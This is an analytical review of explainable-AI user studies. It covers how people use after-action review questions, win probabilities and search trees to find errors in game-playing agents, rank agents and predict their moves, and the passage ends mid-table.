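*Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) adapts a review that the US Army holds after training exercises. The adapted version, after-action review for AI (AAR/AI), takes a person through a fixed series of questions about an agent: what should happen, what did happen, why, and what should change. Eleven students who knew real-time strategy games but had not taken a course in AI tried it on a recorded game of Tug of War.

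The students stopped at every third round and at the last, the 22nd. At each stop they described what had happened and why, and noted anything good, bad or interesting on a card. After they had done this, the researcher gave them a paper diagram of part of the agent's search tree and asked them to think aloud about the agent's reasons. They finished by saying whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and what they would change.

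The diagram showed a win probability, to five decimal places, for every position and purchase. In the last round, the agent's four best purchases had win probabilities of 0.16235, 0.11215, 0.07977 and 0.07858. The diagram showed four possible replies by the opponent to the best purchase, with values of 0.64604, 0.53093, 0.49552 and 0.16235. Minimax gave the purchase the lowest of these, about 16%. If the agent had overlooked that reply, the purchase would have shown about 50%, but someone who saw only the purchase's own number couldn't tell that it depended on a single reply.

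Some students took the numbers as given. One supposed that the agent had made its choices because they had the higher scores. That was correct, but it does not show that the choices were sound. Another student wanted an "easy way to say why it came up with these numbers". The diagram could not provide one, because a reader can follow the tree down to its last row, but the ratings there come straight from a neural network.

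Two students were especially critical of the ratings, and Mai and colleagues suggest this was because they had experience with strategy games. When the agent rated a baneling above a marine, one of them objected that "there's clearly a better answer". The student may well have been right, but the study had no independent ranking of the purchases, so it can't show whether experienced players judged the estimates better or only trusted themselves more.

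A different misreading worried the researchers. Several students saw a long-term plan in the tree. One felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy the opponent's bottom base, and another thought that it had followed a whole game plan from the start. The tree covered two rounds and could not have contained such a plan. (The evaluation function might have learned to favour positions that suit one, but nothing in the diagram would show this.)

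The researchers also sorted by type the 197 statements they counted in answers students gave after seeing the tree. Most concerned the information the agent had used, its reasons for acting, or the outcome, and none judged its play. This is partly because the question asked why the agent had acted, not whether it had acted well. The count also excludes answers about whether students would let the agent decide for them. Every student did at some point take a position on the agent's play and justify it. Mai and colleagues treat this as a sign of advanced understanding, but they measured only the kind of thinking, so the result doesn't show whether the students' judgements were correct.

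### Percentages alone, or percentages with the tree

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, reported the same study again and added a second, in which 22 students used a display on a computer. They randomly assigned each student to one of two versions. One showed the current position and the agent's candidate purchases, each with its win probability. The other also let students open the search tree to see the predicted purchases and positions. Both versions used the same agent and the same search, so the comparison tests what the tree adds to the percentages. It doesn't test whether the percentages themselves help, because every student had them.

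These students did not think aloud. They wrote their answers at seven points in a game that the agent won in round 37, with two minutes to study the display each time. Dodge and colleagues kept the 50 answers, out of 132, that had clearly drawn on the display, and labelled what was in them:

| Type of statement | Percentages only | Percentages and tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation read off the display | 7 | 23 |
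| Inference about the agent or the display | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a flaw, or of confusion | 4 | 9 |

All four reports from the percentages-only group were objections to strategy, and three were about the agent leaving money unspent or buying nothing in round 36. The agent won one round later, so not spending probably did no harm. An agent that maximizes only its chance of winning has no reason to spend once every option appears to lead to a win, so the play these students saw as a flaw may have been sound.

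Students with the tree made similar complaints, but they also named predictions that had failed. One noted that the marines the agent had predicted had not appeared. Another found it interesting that the agent kept predicting an attack in the bottom lane. Dodge and colleagues consider being able to prove a prediction false a key strength of the tree.

A failed forecast is weak evidence that the agent made an error, because the tree paired each of the agent's purchases with the enemy purchase that the agent rated most damaging, which need not be the most likely one. If the enemy buys something less effective, the forecast fails even though the agent reasoned correctly, and the agent ends up with a better chance of winning than it predicted. To establish an error, a student would have to show that the enemy's actual purchase was more damaging than the one in the tree, or that the predicted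 position was wrong even for the purchases both sides did make. The study had no list of true errors to compare the students' reports with, so nobody knows how many of the nine were correct. The group's later experiment with 65 people tested more directly whether people find errors.

Ten students, five in each group, only panned and zoomed the tree, so they saw just the five purchases it showed at the start, which were the ones the agent rated highest. These are a poor sample for finding mistakes, because the list leaves out strong purchases that the evaluation function underrates. In the earlier paper study, one student had complained that the four purchases on display were not the best four, and another had asked to see the choice that the agent rated worst.

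Fifteen students also filled in NASA's standard workload questionnaire. Students who saw only percentages reported higher mental demand than those who had the tree (medians of 14.5 and 11) but less frustration (3 and 9). Percentages alone may leave more for the reader to work out, and the tree may be more annoying to use, but with only fifteen students these differences may be due to chance. One student who had the tree still asked, "Where does the % come from?"

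### Five developers look for flaws

Participants in Lam and colleagues' case study knew where the percentages came from. Three had written much of the system's software, and two had designed the agent and its training. They worked as a team for about four hours over several sessions, trying to find as many flaws as they could.

They had the agent play many games and kept 13 that it lost. They learned little from the opening rounds because most purchases had similar win probabilities, which makes sense if a strong agent can recover from almost any start. So they turned to rounds just before a sudden drop in the win probability. They also looked for rounds in which the estimates for different purchases varied visibly, for example where a graph of the 20 estimates, sorted from best to worst, dropped sharply.

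At these places they opened the tree and found several transition errors. The agent had predicted that a badly damaged base would have more health in round 40 than in round 39, although bases in this game never recover. It had also predicted two immortals for an opponent with no building that produces them. In another tree, the predicted number of marines in the bottom lane depended on what the players bought in the top lane, which cannot affect it.

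The team also found problems with the evaluations. Two lines of play with almost the same purchases led to almost the same position, yet the agent predicted that it would win by destroying the top base in one and the bottom base in the other. In another case, the agent predicted that its own base would fall in round 26, but it continued to a round 27 that could not happen and gave itself some chance of winning there. Lam and colleagues concede that the search procedure may have caused this error, since it should have stopped when the base fell.

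Throughout, the team used the win probability to decide where to look, and the predicted positions and the rules of the game to work out what was wrong. Anyone who knows that bases don't heal can prove the first error without being a strong player. Proving that the percentage for a possible position is wrong is much harder, because it takes either a second estimate that contradicts it, as with the two similar lines, or a better judge of the position than the agent. So transition errors will probably make up a larger share of the errors found this way than of all the agent's errors.

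Searching near sudden drops in the agent's estimated win probability misses mistakes when the estimate stays wrong, because there is no drop to follow. When the drop comes late, as KataGo's did, it points to the wrong move.

Once the team could describe a flaw in one sentence, they could search for it automatically. They wrote a script that looked for rising base health in every tree from six lost games. In four of the six, the agent had expected a base to regain health shortly before the agent lost, in some cases by more than 10%. The error therefore occurred more than once, but the team can't tell whether it lost the agent those games, because they did not run the same count on games that the agent won.

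The tree was too much for even its own developers to read. It can contain thousands of imagined futures, each with many numbers, and Lam and colleagues compare searching it without guidance to looking for a needle in a haystack. The team had no way of knowing how many flaws they had missed. They also did not try the search without win probabilities, so the study can't show how much time the probabilities saved them or whether they would have found the same flaws by watching the lost games.

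Tabatabai and colleagues redesigned the display for people who know the game but not the AI. Their version opens with a timeline of the whole game, including a chart of the estimates for all the candidate purchases in each round. They illustrate it by following an invented user through a game that the real agent lost, so the example shows what the display makes possible but doesn't show how people use it. In round 12, just before the agent's bottom base began to take the damage that decided the game, the estimated chance of winning was still 98% to 99% for most of its purchases. The estimates began to swing only in round 13.

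The invented user also finds the two near-identical purchases with contradictory ratings, mentioned earlier, and blames the transition function. Lam and colleagues attributed a very similar contradiction to the evaluation function. Either diagnosis could be right for its own case. The evaluation function is at fault if the two predicted positions are almost the same but it rates them very differently, and the transition function is at fault if it predicts wildly different positions after such similar purchases. A developer can't tell which is at fault from the percentages alone, and a wrong guess means retraining the wrong part of the agent.

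### Ranking six agents

Dodge and colleagues studied how people decide which of several agents plays best, rather than how they find one flaw in one agent. They used the generalised tic-tac-toe mentioned earlier, on a 9 × 4 board where four in a row wins. Ten people aged 20 to 68 had up to two hours to rank six agents from best to worst. The participants chose which agents should play each other, stepped through the games, thought aloud, and answered AAR/AI questions after each game.

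The best agent was a neural network trained over 125,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. The researchers made the other five by copying this network and adding random noise to the numbers in one of its layers. They established the true ranking by having every pair of agents play 1,000 games.

For each square, the network estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw if the agent moves there. With a 60% chance of winning, 30% of losing and 10% of drawing, for instance, the square's score (win chance minus loss chance) is 0.3. Participants could see these scores in three charts:

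- Scores Through-Time has one column for each of the agent's moves, with a mark for every square on the board and the chosen square in colour.
- Scores On-the-Board gives each square its own small chart, which shows how the score of that square changed during the game.
- Scores Best-to-Worst sorts the scores for one move into a descending curve and keeps the curves from earlier moves in grey.

The scores estimate what would happen if both sides moved at random from then on, not what would happen against the actual opponent. This is because, during training, the researchers played ten random games from each available move and had the network learn the proportions of wins, losses and draws. Suppose the opponent needs one more square to complete a row. A competent opponent takes it at once, but in a random game the opponent gets to that square first only about half the time. The network can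 therefore give roughly even odds to a move that ignores the threat and loses immediately.

One participant did notice that an agent consistently misjudged obvious defensive moves. This could be because the network learns too little about blocking from random games. The noise may also have caused it, since this agent was one of the damaged ones. The noise changed both the moves and the charts, and viewers had no undamaged chart of the same position for comparison.

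The participants ranked the six agents well. Two of the ten participants got the whole order right, which has a 1 in 720 chance of happening with a random guess. On average, participants put 2.9 agents in the correct place, compared with 1 for random guessing. Their errors, added up over the six agents, averaged about 4 places, compared with about 12 for random guessing.

| Agent | Games won in the tournament (of 5,000) | Games won against a random player | People who placed it correctly (of 10) |
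|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undamaged) | 4,470 | 98.2% | 7 |
| 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% | 5 |
| 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% | 3 |
| 4 | 2,017 | 73.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 1,474 | 81.4% | 4 |
| 6 | 503 | 48.0% | 7 |

The agents in the middle were hardest to rank, and the tournament results suggest this was because they were closely matched. Agent 3 won only 526 of its 1,000 games against agent 4, so a single game between them is almost no evidence of which is better. The order also depends on the opponent, since agent 5 did better than agent 4 against a random player. More games would help with close calls like these, and Dodge and colleagues conclude that more finely detailed charts are needed.

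#### Reading the charts and judging the agents

After about five minutes with the Through-Time chart, one participant said that the best agent's "gauge of win probability is flawed", because the agent could have guaranteed a win earlier. The random training games would explain this, since a forced win doesn't look certain if the simulated winner moves at random and may fail to complete the row. Despite doubting the win probabilities, the participant went on using the chart for more than an hour and ranked all six agents correctly, with this one first.

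Another participant noticed that an agent had made the move that won the game, yet its estimate for that move was still below 100%, an indisputable error. This participant placed none of the six agents correctly. Spotting a faulty estimate and judging the overall quality of play seem to be separate skills, although two people are too few to establish this.

A third participant first assumed that a steep Best-to-Worst curve meant a good agent. The curve shows only how far apart an agent's scores are. Noise can make it steep, and a strong agent's curve will be nearly flat when many squares are equally good. An unusual method helped the participant drop this assumption after seeing more moves. The participant kept a game open for each agent against the same opponent, advanced every game by two moves, and compared the charts, rather than finishing one game at a time. This took 357 switches between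 agents, more than 20 times as many as anyone else made. The resulting ranking placed two agents correctly.

Preferences among the charts varied widely. Two people used Through-Time almost exclusively, and one of them said it felt familiar from the win-probability charts in sports coverage. Another refused to use On-the-Board because they found it too busy. Later studies with the same charts gave people the narrower task of predicting the agent's next move.

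#### Many games or few

Dodge and colleagues compared participants by how they had spent their time. Four people watched many games and gave each one only a few minutes, and they placed 4.25 agents correctly on average. Five people watched fewer games and studied each more closely, and they placed 2. (The tenth watched few games and did not spend long on them either.)

The researchers point out that people who watch many games are less likely to be misled by freak results. One of the two people who ranked the agents perfectly watched 34 games, and the weaker agent won about a quarter of them. In one, the worst agent beat the best, which happened in 25 of the 1,000 tournament games, but this viewer then saw the best agent beat the worst four times. One of the close readers saw the best agent only once, in a game it lost to agent 3, and did not rank it first.

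If that explains the gap, the charts may have had little to do with it, because anyone who watches enough games and tallies the winners will end up with a decent ranking. The other participant with a perfect score kept such a tally by making a drawing for each agent that listed its opponents and results. Only one of the four people who watched many games wrote anything about what the charts meant, and when the form asked what in the charts had helped, they often declined to answer or wrote "nothing". But they moved the cursor over the charts and appeared to look at them, so they may have used them without saying so.

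Studying the charts closely may also have hurt participants' rankings by giving one memorable game too much weight. The close readers ranked the agents worse, though their comments were more thoughtful. But participants chose their own strategies, and people who grasped the game quickly may have both moved through it faster and ranked the agents better.

The gap also depends on very few people. Both perfect rankings came from the group of four, and the other two members placed 2.5 agents correctly on average, hardly more than the close readers' 2. The study had no third group that watched the games without charts, which would have helped separate these explanations.

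There is one hint that the charts contributed something beyond the results. The participant who kept the drawings correctly ranked agent 3 above agent 4, the closest pair in the tournament, and explained that agent 3's decisions in the graphs had made sense. But a random guess would also have had a 50% chance of putting the two in the right order.

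## An experiment on finding errors in the estimates

The researchers in the think-aloud studies had no list of the agent's true errors, so they couldn't tell how many of the flaws people reported were real. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) drew up such a list for the Tug of War agent and counted how many of the errors people found. Everyone in the experiment saw the agent's own win probabilities and part of its search tree, and half also followed the AAR/AI questions. On average, people with the questions found the equivalent of 2.3 errors out of 10, compared with 0.8 for people without them.

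### The players and their task

The 65 participants had each spent at least ten hours on real-time strategy games but had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. A coin flip assigned 33 of them to get the questions and 32 to go without. Because of the pandemic, they joined from home by video call, two to a session on average. Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues report in *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans* that the researchers could not watch the participants' screens, so they put quiz questions into the tutorial to check attention and followed participants' activity on a live dashboard.

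The tutorial took 30 to 40 minutes and covered the game, the display and some example problems. The researchers told participants that they would watch a game the agent lost, and that their main task was to find problems in what it did. They deliberately left "problem" undefined, telling them, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem."

The recording stopped at rounds 8 and 15. At each stop, everyone predicted what the agent would buy, watched the round, and wrote down what the agent had done. The group with the questions also wrote why they thought it did so and what they would change. Then the display appeared, and participants had 10 to 40 minutes to click on anything that looked wrong and describe it. For each problem, the group with the questions again answered what, why and what should change, and could add a label of their own. They had to finish one row of the display before starting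 another. The other group moved around the display freely and answered fewer questions about each problem.

The display covered five of the 20 purchases the agent had searched: the two it rated highest, one from the middle and the two it rated lowest. Each purchase led to a predicted position, and a second round of purchases led from there to positions one minute ahead. The display showed the agent's win probability as a large percentage with four bars, one for each base. Each bar showed the chance that its base would fall and the chance that it would be the weakest after round 40. The game always ends in one of these eight ways, so the eight chances add up to 100%, and the four for the enemy's bases add up to the agent's win probability.

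### The ten errors

Khanna and colleagues built their list of errors by writing scripts to search for objectively wrong predictions, such as those that break the rules of the game, and checking the results by hand. People rarely found the subtler errors in trial runs, so the researchers edited the display to exaggerate nine of the ten. They left only error 6 as the agent had made it.

| Error | Round | Type | What the display showed |
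|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Evaluation | A near-certain loss after one purchase and a near-certain win after an almost identical one |
| 2 | 8 | Transition | 21 of the agent's marines in the top lane, with four buildings to produce them |
| 3 | 8 | Transition | A badly damaged base that regained health |
| 4 | 8 | Transition | Two enemy immortals, when the enemy had only just bought its one immortal building |
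| 5 | 8 | Evaluation | The agent's own base at zero health, but a forecast that the agent would win |
| 6 | 15 | Transition | One marine fewer in one of three futures, though the purchases in that lane were the same in all three |
| 7 | 15 | Evaluation | A likely win through the bottom lane, where the agent had bought nothing |
| 8 | 15 | Transition | An enemy immortal, with no building to produce it |
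| 9 | 15 | Evaluation | An enemy base at zero health, but a forecast that the agent would lose |
| 10 | 15 | Evaluation | The agent's own base at zero health, but a 23% chance that the agent would win |

The table sorts the errors by their descriptions. Khanna and colleagues' list labels error 8 as an evaluation error and error 10 as a transition error, which looks like a mistake. If their analysis used those labels, the results for each type include one error of the other type.

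Error 1 is the clearest case of a wrong win probability. The display showed that if the agent followed its first purchase with one marine building, it had a more than 99% chance of winning, by destroying the enemy's top base. If it followed with two, its chance was 0.1%, and it expected to lose its own bottom base. Marine buildings are the cheapest in the game, and an extra one can't plausibly turn a sure win into a sure loss. If the true chance of winning is about the same in both cases, at least one of the percentages is off by at least about 50 points.

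Participants could judge which estimate was wrong by comparing the other follow-up purchases. These also led to a forecast win, so the 0.1% estimate was the exception. That is reasonable evidence of an error, although all the estimates came from the same network and could share a mistake. In this case, the researchers had made the contradiction starker by changing a forecast win into a forecast loss.

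The position rated at 0.1% also contained error 2, the 21 marines. So many marines on the agent's side should have made a loss even less believable. But Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that two errors in the same position made it harder to tell which one a participant was reporting.

Error 1 probably would not have made the agent play worse. A minimax search uses only the highest-rated of the agent's follow-up purchases, so it would ignore the one at 0.1% and take the one at 99%. The percentage beside the first purchase would stay the same. The opposite error, a high rating for a losing follow-up, could have led the agent to choose the wrong first purchase. A participant who found error 1 had therefore found a real fault in the estimates, but not necessarily in the agent's play.

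Errors 5, 9 and 10 are easier to prove, because the game ends when a base reaches zero health. Anyone who remembers that rule and reads the health bars can see that the forecast is impossible. Error 7 shows only as a suspicious split between the lanes. The edited bars gave a 76% chance of winning through the enemy's bottom base and 20% through the top one, so the agent's total chance of winning was at least 96%. A display with a single percentage would have hidden the error.

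The experiment measures how well people find estimates that contradict the rules or each other, which are probably the easiest errors to catch. None of the five evaluation errors is an ordinary misjudgement, such as showing 75% for a plausible position that should show 55%. The researchers could not have proved an error of that kind from the rules.

### How many errors people found

For each error, a participant could earn one point for marking the right place and another for describing the error, with half a point for a partial description. Recall is the points earned divided by the 20 available. Precision is the points earned divided by twice the number of reports submitted. Repeat reports of the same error earned no additional points but still counted toward the number of reports.

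| Average per person | With the questions | Without the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten errors | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Recall, evaluation errors | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Recall, transition errors | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Precision, all ten errors | 0.179 | 0.116 |
| Precision, evaluation errors | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Precision, transition errors | 0.122 | 0.078 |

A recall of 0.233 is equivalent to correctly locating and fully describing 2.3 errors. Someone could get the same score by clicking on four or five errors without explaining any of them. In the group without the questions, the standard deviation of recall (0.105) was larger than the mean (0.080), so many people probably found no errors or almost none.

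Recall differed between the groups by a little over one standard deviation, a large difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The evidence on precision is weaker. If the questions had no effect, a difference as big as the one between 0.179 and 0.116 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The differences for evaluation errors and transition errors separately were not statistically significant.

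People with the questions reported twice as many problems as the other group, but their precision was no lower, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain why they found more errors. On average, they submitted 6.9 more reports and found 1.5 more errors, or 0.22 errors per additional report, compared with 0.13 errors per report in the group without the questions. The extra reports were therefore at least as accurate as the rest, though some may have been counted as correct because of a lucky click in the right place.

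In their abstract, Khanna and colleagues say that participants with the questions were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular error, but the figure behind this is an odds ratio of 5.9, which compares odds rather than probabilities. If 10% of people without the questions find an error, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 5.9 gives odds of 5.9 to 9, or a probability of about 40%, which is four times the original 10%. Average recall is a simpler guide, and it was 2.9 times as high with the questions.

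Alan Fern, one of the researchers, said in Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* that the difference "surprised us a bit", and that good tools for looking into an AI system are "only part of the story". The recall of the group without the questions supports him. Its members had the win probabilities, the predicted positions and a long tutorial, but still missed more than 90% of the errors.

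#### Evaluation errors and transition errors

The questions helped people find both types of error. Out of five evaluation errors, people found the equivalent of 1.0 with the questions and 0.4 without. For the five transition errors, the figures were 1.3 and 0.4.

Participants found only a slightly larger share of the transition errors than of the evaluation errors, although the rules of the game expose transition errors and should make them easier to find. Among people with the questions, the gap in recall was 0.05, about 1.5 times its standard error (estimated from the published standard deviations), so it could easily be chance. Among people without the questions, there was practically no gap. The small difference is less surprising given that most of the evaluation errors on the list also broke a rule or contradicted a neighbouring estimate.

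The group with the questions found each of the ten errors more often than the other group did. None of the 32 people in the other group found error 6, the missing marine, which was the only error the researchers had not exaggerated. One error can't show that exaggeration made the others easier to find, and Khanna and colleagues saw no sign that more heavily exaggerated errors were easier to find. But error 6 is the only direct evidence of how often people find an error at its natural size. The true rate for this error among similar people without the questions is unlikely to be above 9%.

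#### Time, effort and labels

The group with the questions spent significantly longer on the display at both stops. Everyone had up to 40 minutes per stop, so the questions may have helped partly by keeping people looking longer than they otherwise would have. None of the five workload ratings differed significantly between the groups, but 14 of the 65 people did not fill in the questionnaire, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

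The labels give some idea of how people searched. Participants who used labels about AI or predictions, about counting, or about the game tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling helped people see patterns across several errors. The correlations may instead reflect how many problems people reported, since those who reported more would have written more of these labels and had more chances to score. One participant who used the label "winning percentage" earned 14 of the 20 points, three times the group's average.

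Comparing win probabilities could also mislead people. One participant thought the agent's chance of winning should have risen instead of staying at 98%, because the agent had added a baneling while predicting that the opponent would save money. But an estimate that already accounts for good play should not rise when the agent buys well, so the unchanged 98% may have been correct.

### How the design may have moved the results

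Everyone in the experiment used the display, so the results don't measure how much it helps. A group without the display could not have taken the same test, because all ten errors were in the display, and people watching only the game would not have seen its predicted marines or percentages. Measuring the display's effect would require a task that people can do with or without it, such as picking out the agent's bad purchases.

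The researchers could have made a smaller addition, a third group that saw the predicted positions without win probabilities. Comparing how many transition errors each group found would have tested the effect of the probabilities. They might help by drawing attention to suspicious positions, as they did for the developers in the earlier case study, but they might also take time away from checking the positions.

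The group without the questions also did more than look at the display. They predicted the agent's purchases and described what it did, which are both steps in AAR/AI. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, a summary of the team's studies, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues explain that they ask for predictions so that people second-guess the agent instead of passively going along with it. They did not test this step separately. If predicting helps, people with only the display would do even worse than 0.080, and the full procedure helps more than the difference between the groups suggests. It is also unclear which part of the procedure made that difference, since the other group received the extra questions, the labels and the row-by-row order together.

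Several features of the experiment probably made the errors easier to find than they would be in ordinary use:

- Participants knew that the agent would lose and that they were there to find problems. Someone watching an agent that usually wins has less reason to look.
- The tutorial was long and gave examples of the kinds of problems to look for.
- The researchers chose two rounds that contained errors and cut the search tree down to a part that included all ten. A real user would face thousands of predicted positions, most of them irrelevant.
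- They exaggerated nine of the errors.

Other features of the study may have lowered recall. The sessions lasted two hours including the tutorial, and Khanna and colleagues think this was too little time to finish the task. Participants had no training in AI, while the agent's developers would have known better where to look. Nobody told participants what counted as an error, so some may have noticed one of the ten and not thought it worth reporting.

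The scoring probably understates precision. The researchers invited people to judge by their own standards, then scored them against a fixed list. A participant who reported that the agent had wasted its money may have been right, but the report did not count as correct. Repeated reports of the same error also lowered precision. Participants in the group with the questions used about 70 of their roughly 435 reports to mark something as not a problem after all. If the researchers counted those as reported errors, the group's actual precision was higher than 0.179.

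The display may also have contained real errors that were not on the list. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, searched all the trees from one lost game of Tug of War for predictions in which the enemy's top base gained health, which the rules forbid. They found 26,540 among 103,520 predicted positions, about one in four, and 2,403 for the agent's own top base. If the trees in Khanna and colleagues' experiment contained similar errors, some of the reports that earned no points could have been correct.

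Using edited errors was a reasonable way to measure what people notice. Dodge (2022), in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, argues that when researchers can manipulate an agent in a controlled way, they can judge an explanation by whether it exposes the manipulation. However, the score applies only to the manipulated errors. Khanna and colleagues point out that the time limit and the exaggerations affected both groups equally. This supports the conclusion that the questions helped, but not the estimated size of the benefit. If the errors were not exaggerated, the questions might help less because almost nobody would find the errors, or more because careful reading would matter more.

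The conclusion that people miss most errors is better supported. Recall was low even though participants knew that there were problems, had practised with the display, and saw errors that the researchers had made larger. Without that help, people would probably have found fewer. More time might have raised recall, but participants without the questions spent less time on the display than those who had them, so the time limit was probably not why most of them missed errors.

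### Replications and written rules

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have directly replicated the experiment, and nobody has tried the same comparison with a chess or Go program. The research team expected the benefit to carry over to other domains. XAITK's page about the tool, *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, calls the benefits "believed to be domain-independent" but notes that the interface was made for this one game.

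Researchers who study explanations of game-playing and similar agents still think such experiments are too rare. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that most work in the field never tests its explanations on people, and that the studies that do often ask only how confident people feel or how well they think they understand. Khanna and colleagues avoided that weakness by counting the errors people found. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, note that few studies compare how well different explanations help people find faults, even though this is one of their main purposes. They propose a different test, in which people work out an agent's goal from an explanation of its decisions in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

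In the closest follow-up, *Beyond Value*, users write rules instead of inspecting the display by eye. Each rule gives a condition that the agent's predictions should never meet, such as a base gaining health, and the program searches every tree for predictions that meet it. Rules can also cover win probabilities, for example that swapping the top and bottom lanes in a position should not change the agent's chance of winning.

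After a 30-minute tutorial, seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but did not know the game spent up to 90 minutes writing rules. They wrote 126. The researchers judged 98 sound, meaning that any violation is a true error. Another 12 described things that usually hold, so a violation deserves a closer look, and 16 were based on a wrong assumption about the game. About 40 of the 110 useful rules were about who should win or what the win probability could be. One student wrote that if the agent's top base is at zero health, its chance of winning in that lane should be zero, and the agent broke this rule.

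Once someone has written a sound rule, the search misses no violations in the trees it covers, while the people in Khanna and colleagues' experiment could overlook an error they were shown. This does not show that rules work better overall, because the study of rules had no comparison group, its participants knew more about AI, and it counted good rules rather than the share of known errors that people found. Like Khanna and colleagues' list, rules also miss a win probability that is wrong but consistent and plausible.

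## Experiments on predicting an agent's moves from its scores

Khanna and colleagues tested whether people could find errors in an agent's estimates. Other experiments test whether people can learn from the estimates how the agent judges positions. If they can, they should be able to predict its next move. Participants watch the agent play with its scores on display, then name its next move before they see it. The experimenter has to hide the scores for that move, because otherwise participants could just pick the move with the highest score. Instead, they have to work out how the agent will score the new position from how it scored earlier ones.

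Predicting an agent's moves correctly would show that people understand the agent, not that its play is sound. Someone who knows about KataGo's weakness with circular groups can correctly predict that it will make a losing move. People can also fail to predict good moves, as when a club player can't foresee many of Stockfish's moves because Stockfish plays so much better. Participants can predict some moves from the board alone, such as one that completes a winning row. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group without the display to show that the scores helped.

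### Predicted points in a four-way choice

The largest of these experiments, from 2020, had 124 participants and used a game called Four Towers. The player controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and chooses which quadrant to attack. Damaging enemies earns points, and attacking allies or towns loses them. The agent estimates how many points it would collect in total after each possible attack and picks the attack with the highest estimate. Each estimate is the sum of separate predictions, such as the points the agent will gain by damaging enemies and the points it will lose by taking damage.

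Researchers at Oregon State University compared four groups of about 30 people, none of them computer science majors. One group saw reward bars, which chart the separate predictions for each attack. Another saw heat maps of the objects that mattered most to the agent's estimates. The researchers made these maps by altering objects such as enemy tanks and measuring how much the estimates changed. The third group saw both bars and heat maps, and the fourth saw neither. Everyone predicted 14 of the agent's decisions and explained their reasoning. After each prediction, they saw the actual decision, along with any bars or heat maps for it.

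Reward bars, like win-probability displays, show what the agent expects to follow from each move. But they measure it in points, which have no fixed scale like that of win probability, where 50% means an even game. At one decision, the four attacks had predicted totals of 31, −28, −284 and −313 points, which don't give the chance of winning. The bars also divide each total by source, which a single percentage does not.

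The groups did not differ significantly in how many decisions they predicted correctly. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data with measures that give credit for near misses, and again found no significant differences. The researchers also built a statistical model of the predictions and removed the least useful variables one at a time. The first variable they removed was the one indicating which explanations people had seen.

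They also ranked the four quadrants by how many people in each group had predicted them, and compared this with the agent's ranking. The group with both explanations matched the agent best, or tied for best, on 10 of the 14 decisions. The group with only heat maps and the group with neither explanation each did so on 8, and the group with only reward bars on 7. All four groups tied on five decisions, so these counts are weak evidence for any explanation. The study could also have missed a modest benefit, because with about 30 people per group, comparing two groups has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

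The researchers also used what people wrote about the agent to score how well they understood it, and on this measure the researchers did find a benefit. People who had both explanations scored higher than people who had one or neither (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024, *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*). This doesn't show that reward bars alone improve understanding.

### Giving credit for near misses

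Scoring predictions as right or wrong works badly when an agent has many possible moves. Koujalgi and colleagues showed this in a new experiment with 86 people, none of whom studied computer science. They used the earlier ranking study's four-in-a-row game, which has a 36-square board. Participants watched an agent play three games, then predicted four of its moves in another game.

Only 10 of the 86 people predicted the first move correctly. Three got the second right and three got the third, about as many as random guessing would produce. But the guesses weren't random, since 61.6% of participants chose G3 on the second prediction. The agent played D2, but it had rated G3 among its four best squares. Under right-or-wrong scoring, G3 earns no more credit than a pointless move in the corner. About nine in ten people predicted the fourth move, which won the game. When nearly everyone is wrong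 or nearly everyone is right, the score can't show whether one display works better than another.

Koujalgi and colleagues therefore propose a measure called loss in value:

loss in value = agent's score for the move it made − agent's score for the move the person predicted

The scores are win chance minus loss chance, as in the ranking study. At the first prediction, the agent's best square scored 0.2118 and its second-best 0.2009. If the agent takes the best square and a participant predicts the second-best, the participant's loss is 0.2118 − 0.2009 = 0.0109. At the second prediction, the top two scores were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so the same mistake gives a loss of 0.0427, about four times as large. If draws are rare, the gap in win probability is about half the loss, so by the agent's own estimate the participant's square was about half a percentage point worse than the agent's at the first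 prediction and about two points worse at the second.

The researchers also use loss in rank, which is the number of places the predicted square falls below the agent's move in the agent's ranking. Both near misses have a loss in rank of 1, so this measure doesn't reflect how close the predicted square's score was to that of the agent's move.

#### The agent's scores as a yardstick

Any error in the agent's scores carries over into loss in value. Suppose the opponent is about to complete a row and the agent should block, but it scores the block at 0.05 and an irrelevant square at 0.30, so it plays the irrelevant square. Someone who predicts the block, the sound move, has a loss of 0.25, while someone who predicts another irrelevant square, scored at 0.29, has a loss of only 0.01 and appears to understand the agent almost perfectly.

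This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well people understand the agent, because its mistaken scores lead it to play as it does. But a low loss doesn't mean someone can tell good moves from bad ones. This matters especially here because the agents, like those in the ranking study, had added noise and estimates learned from random play.

The measure also depends on how widely the agent's scores vary. If an agent scores every square between 0.20 and 0.22, no one's loss can exceed 0.02, however little they understand the agent. Average losses are therefore comparable between groups who predict the same moves by the same agent, but not necessarily between agents.

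### Predicting with and without the charts

In this line of work, Koujalgi and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of whether win estimates help people predict an agent's moves, because one group had no charts. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups, which saw none, one, two or all three of the score charts from the ranking study. The group without charts could still watch the games and go back to earlier positions.

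These are the average losses over the four predictions, with lower figures indicating better predictions:

| Charts shown | Loss in value | Loss in rank |
|---|---|---|
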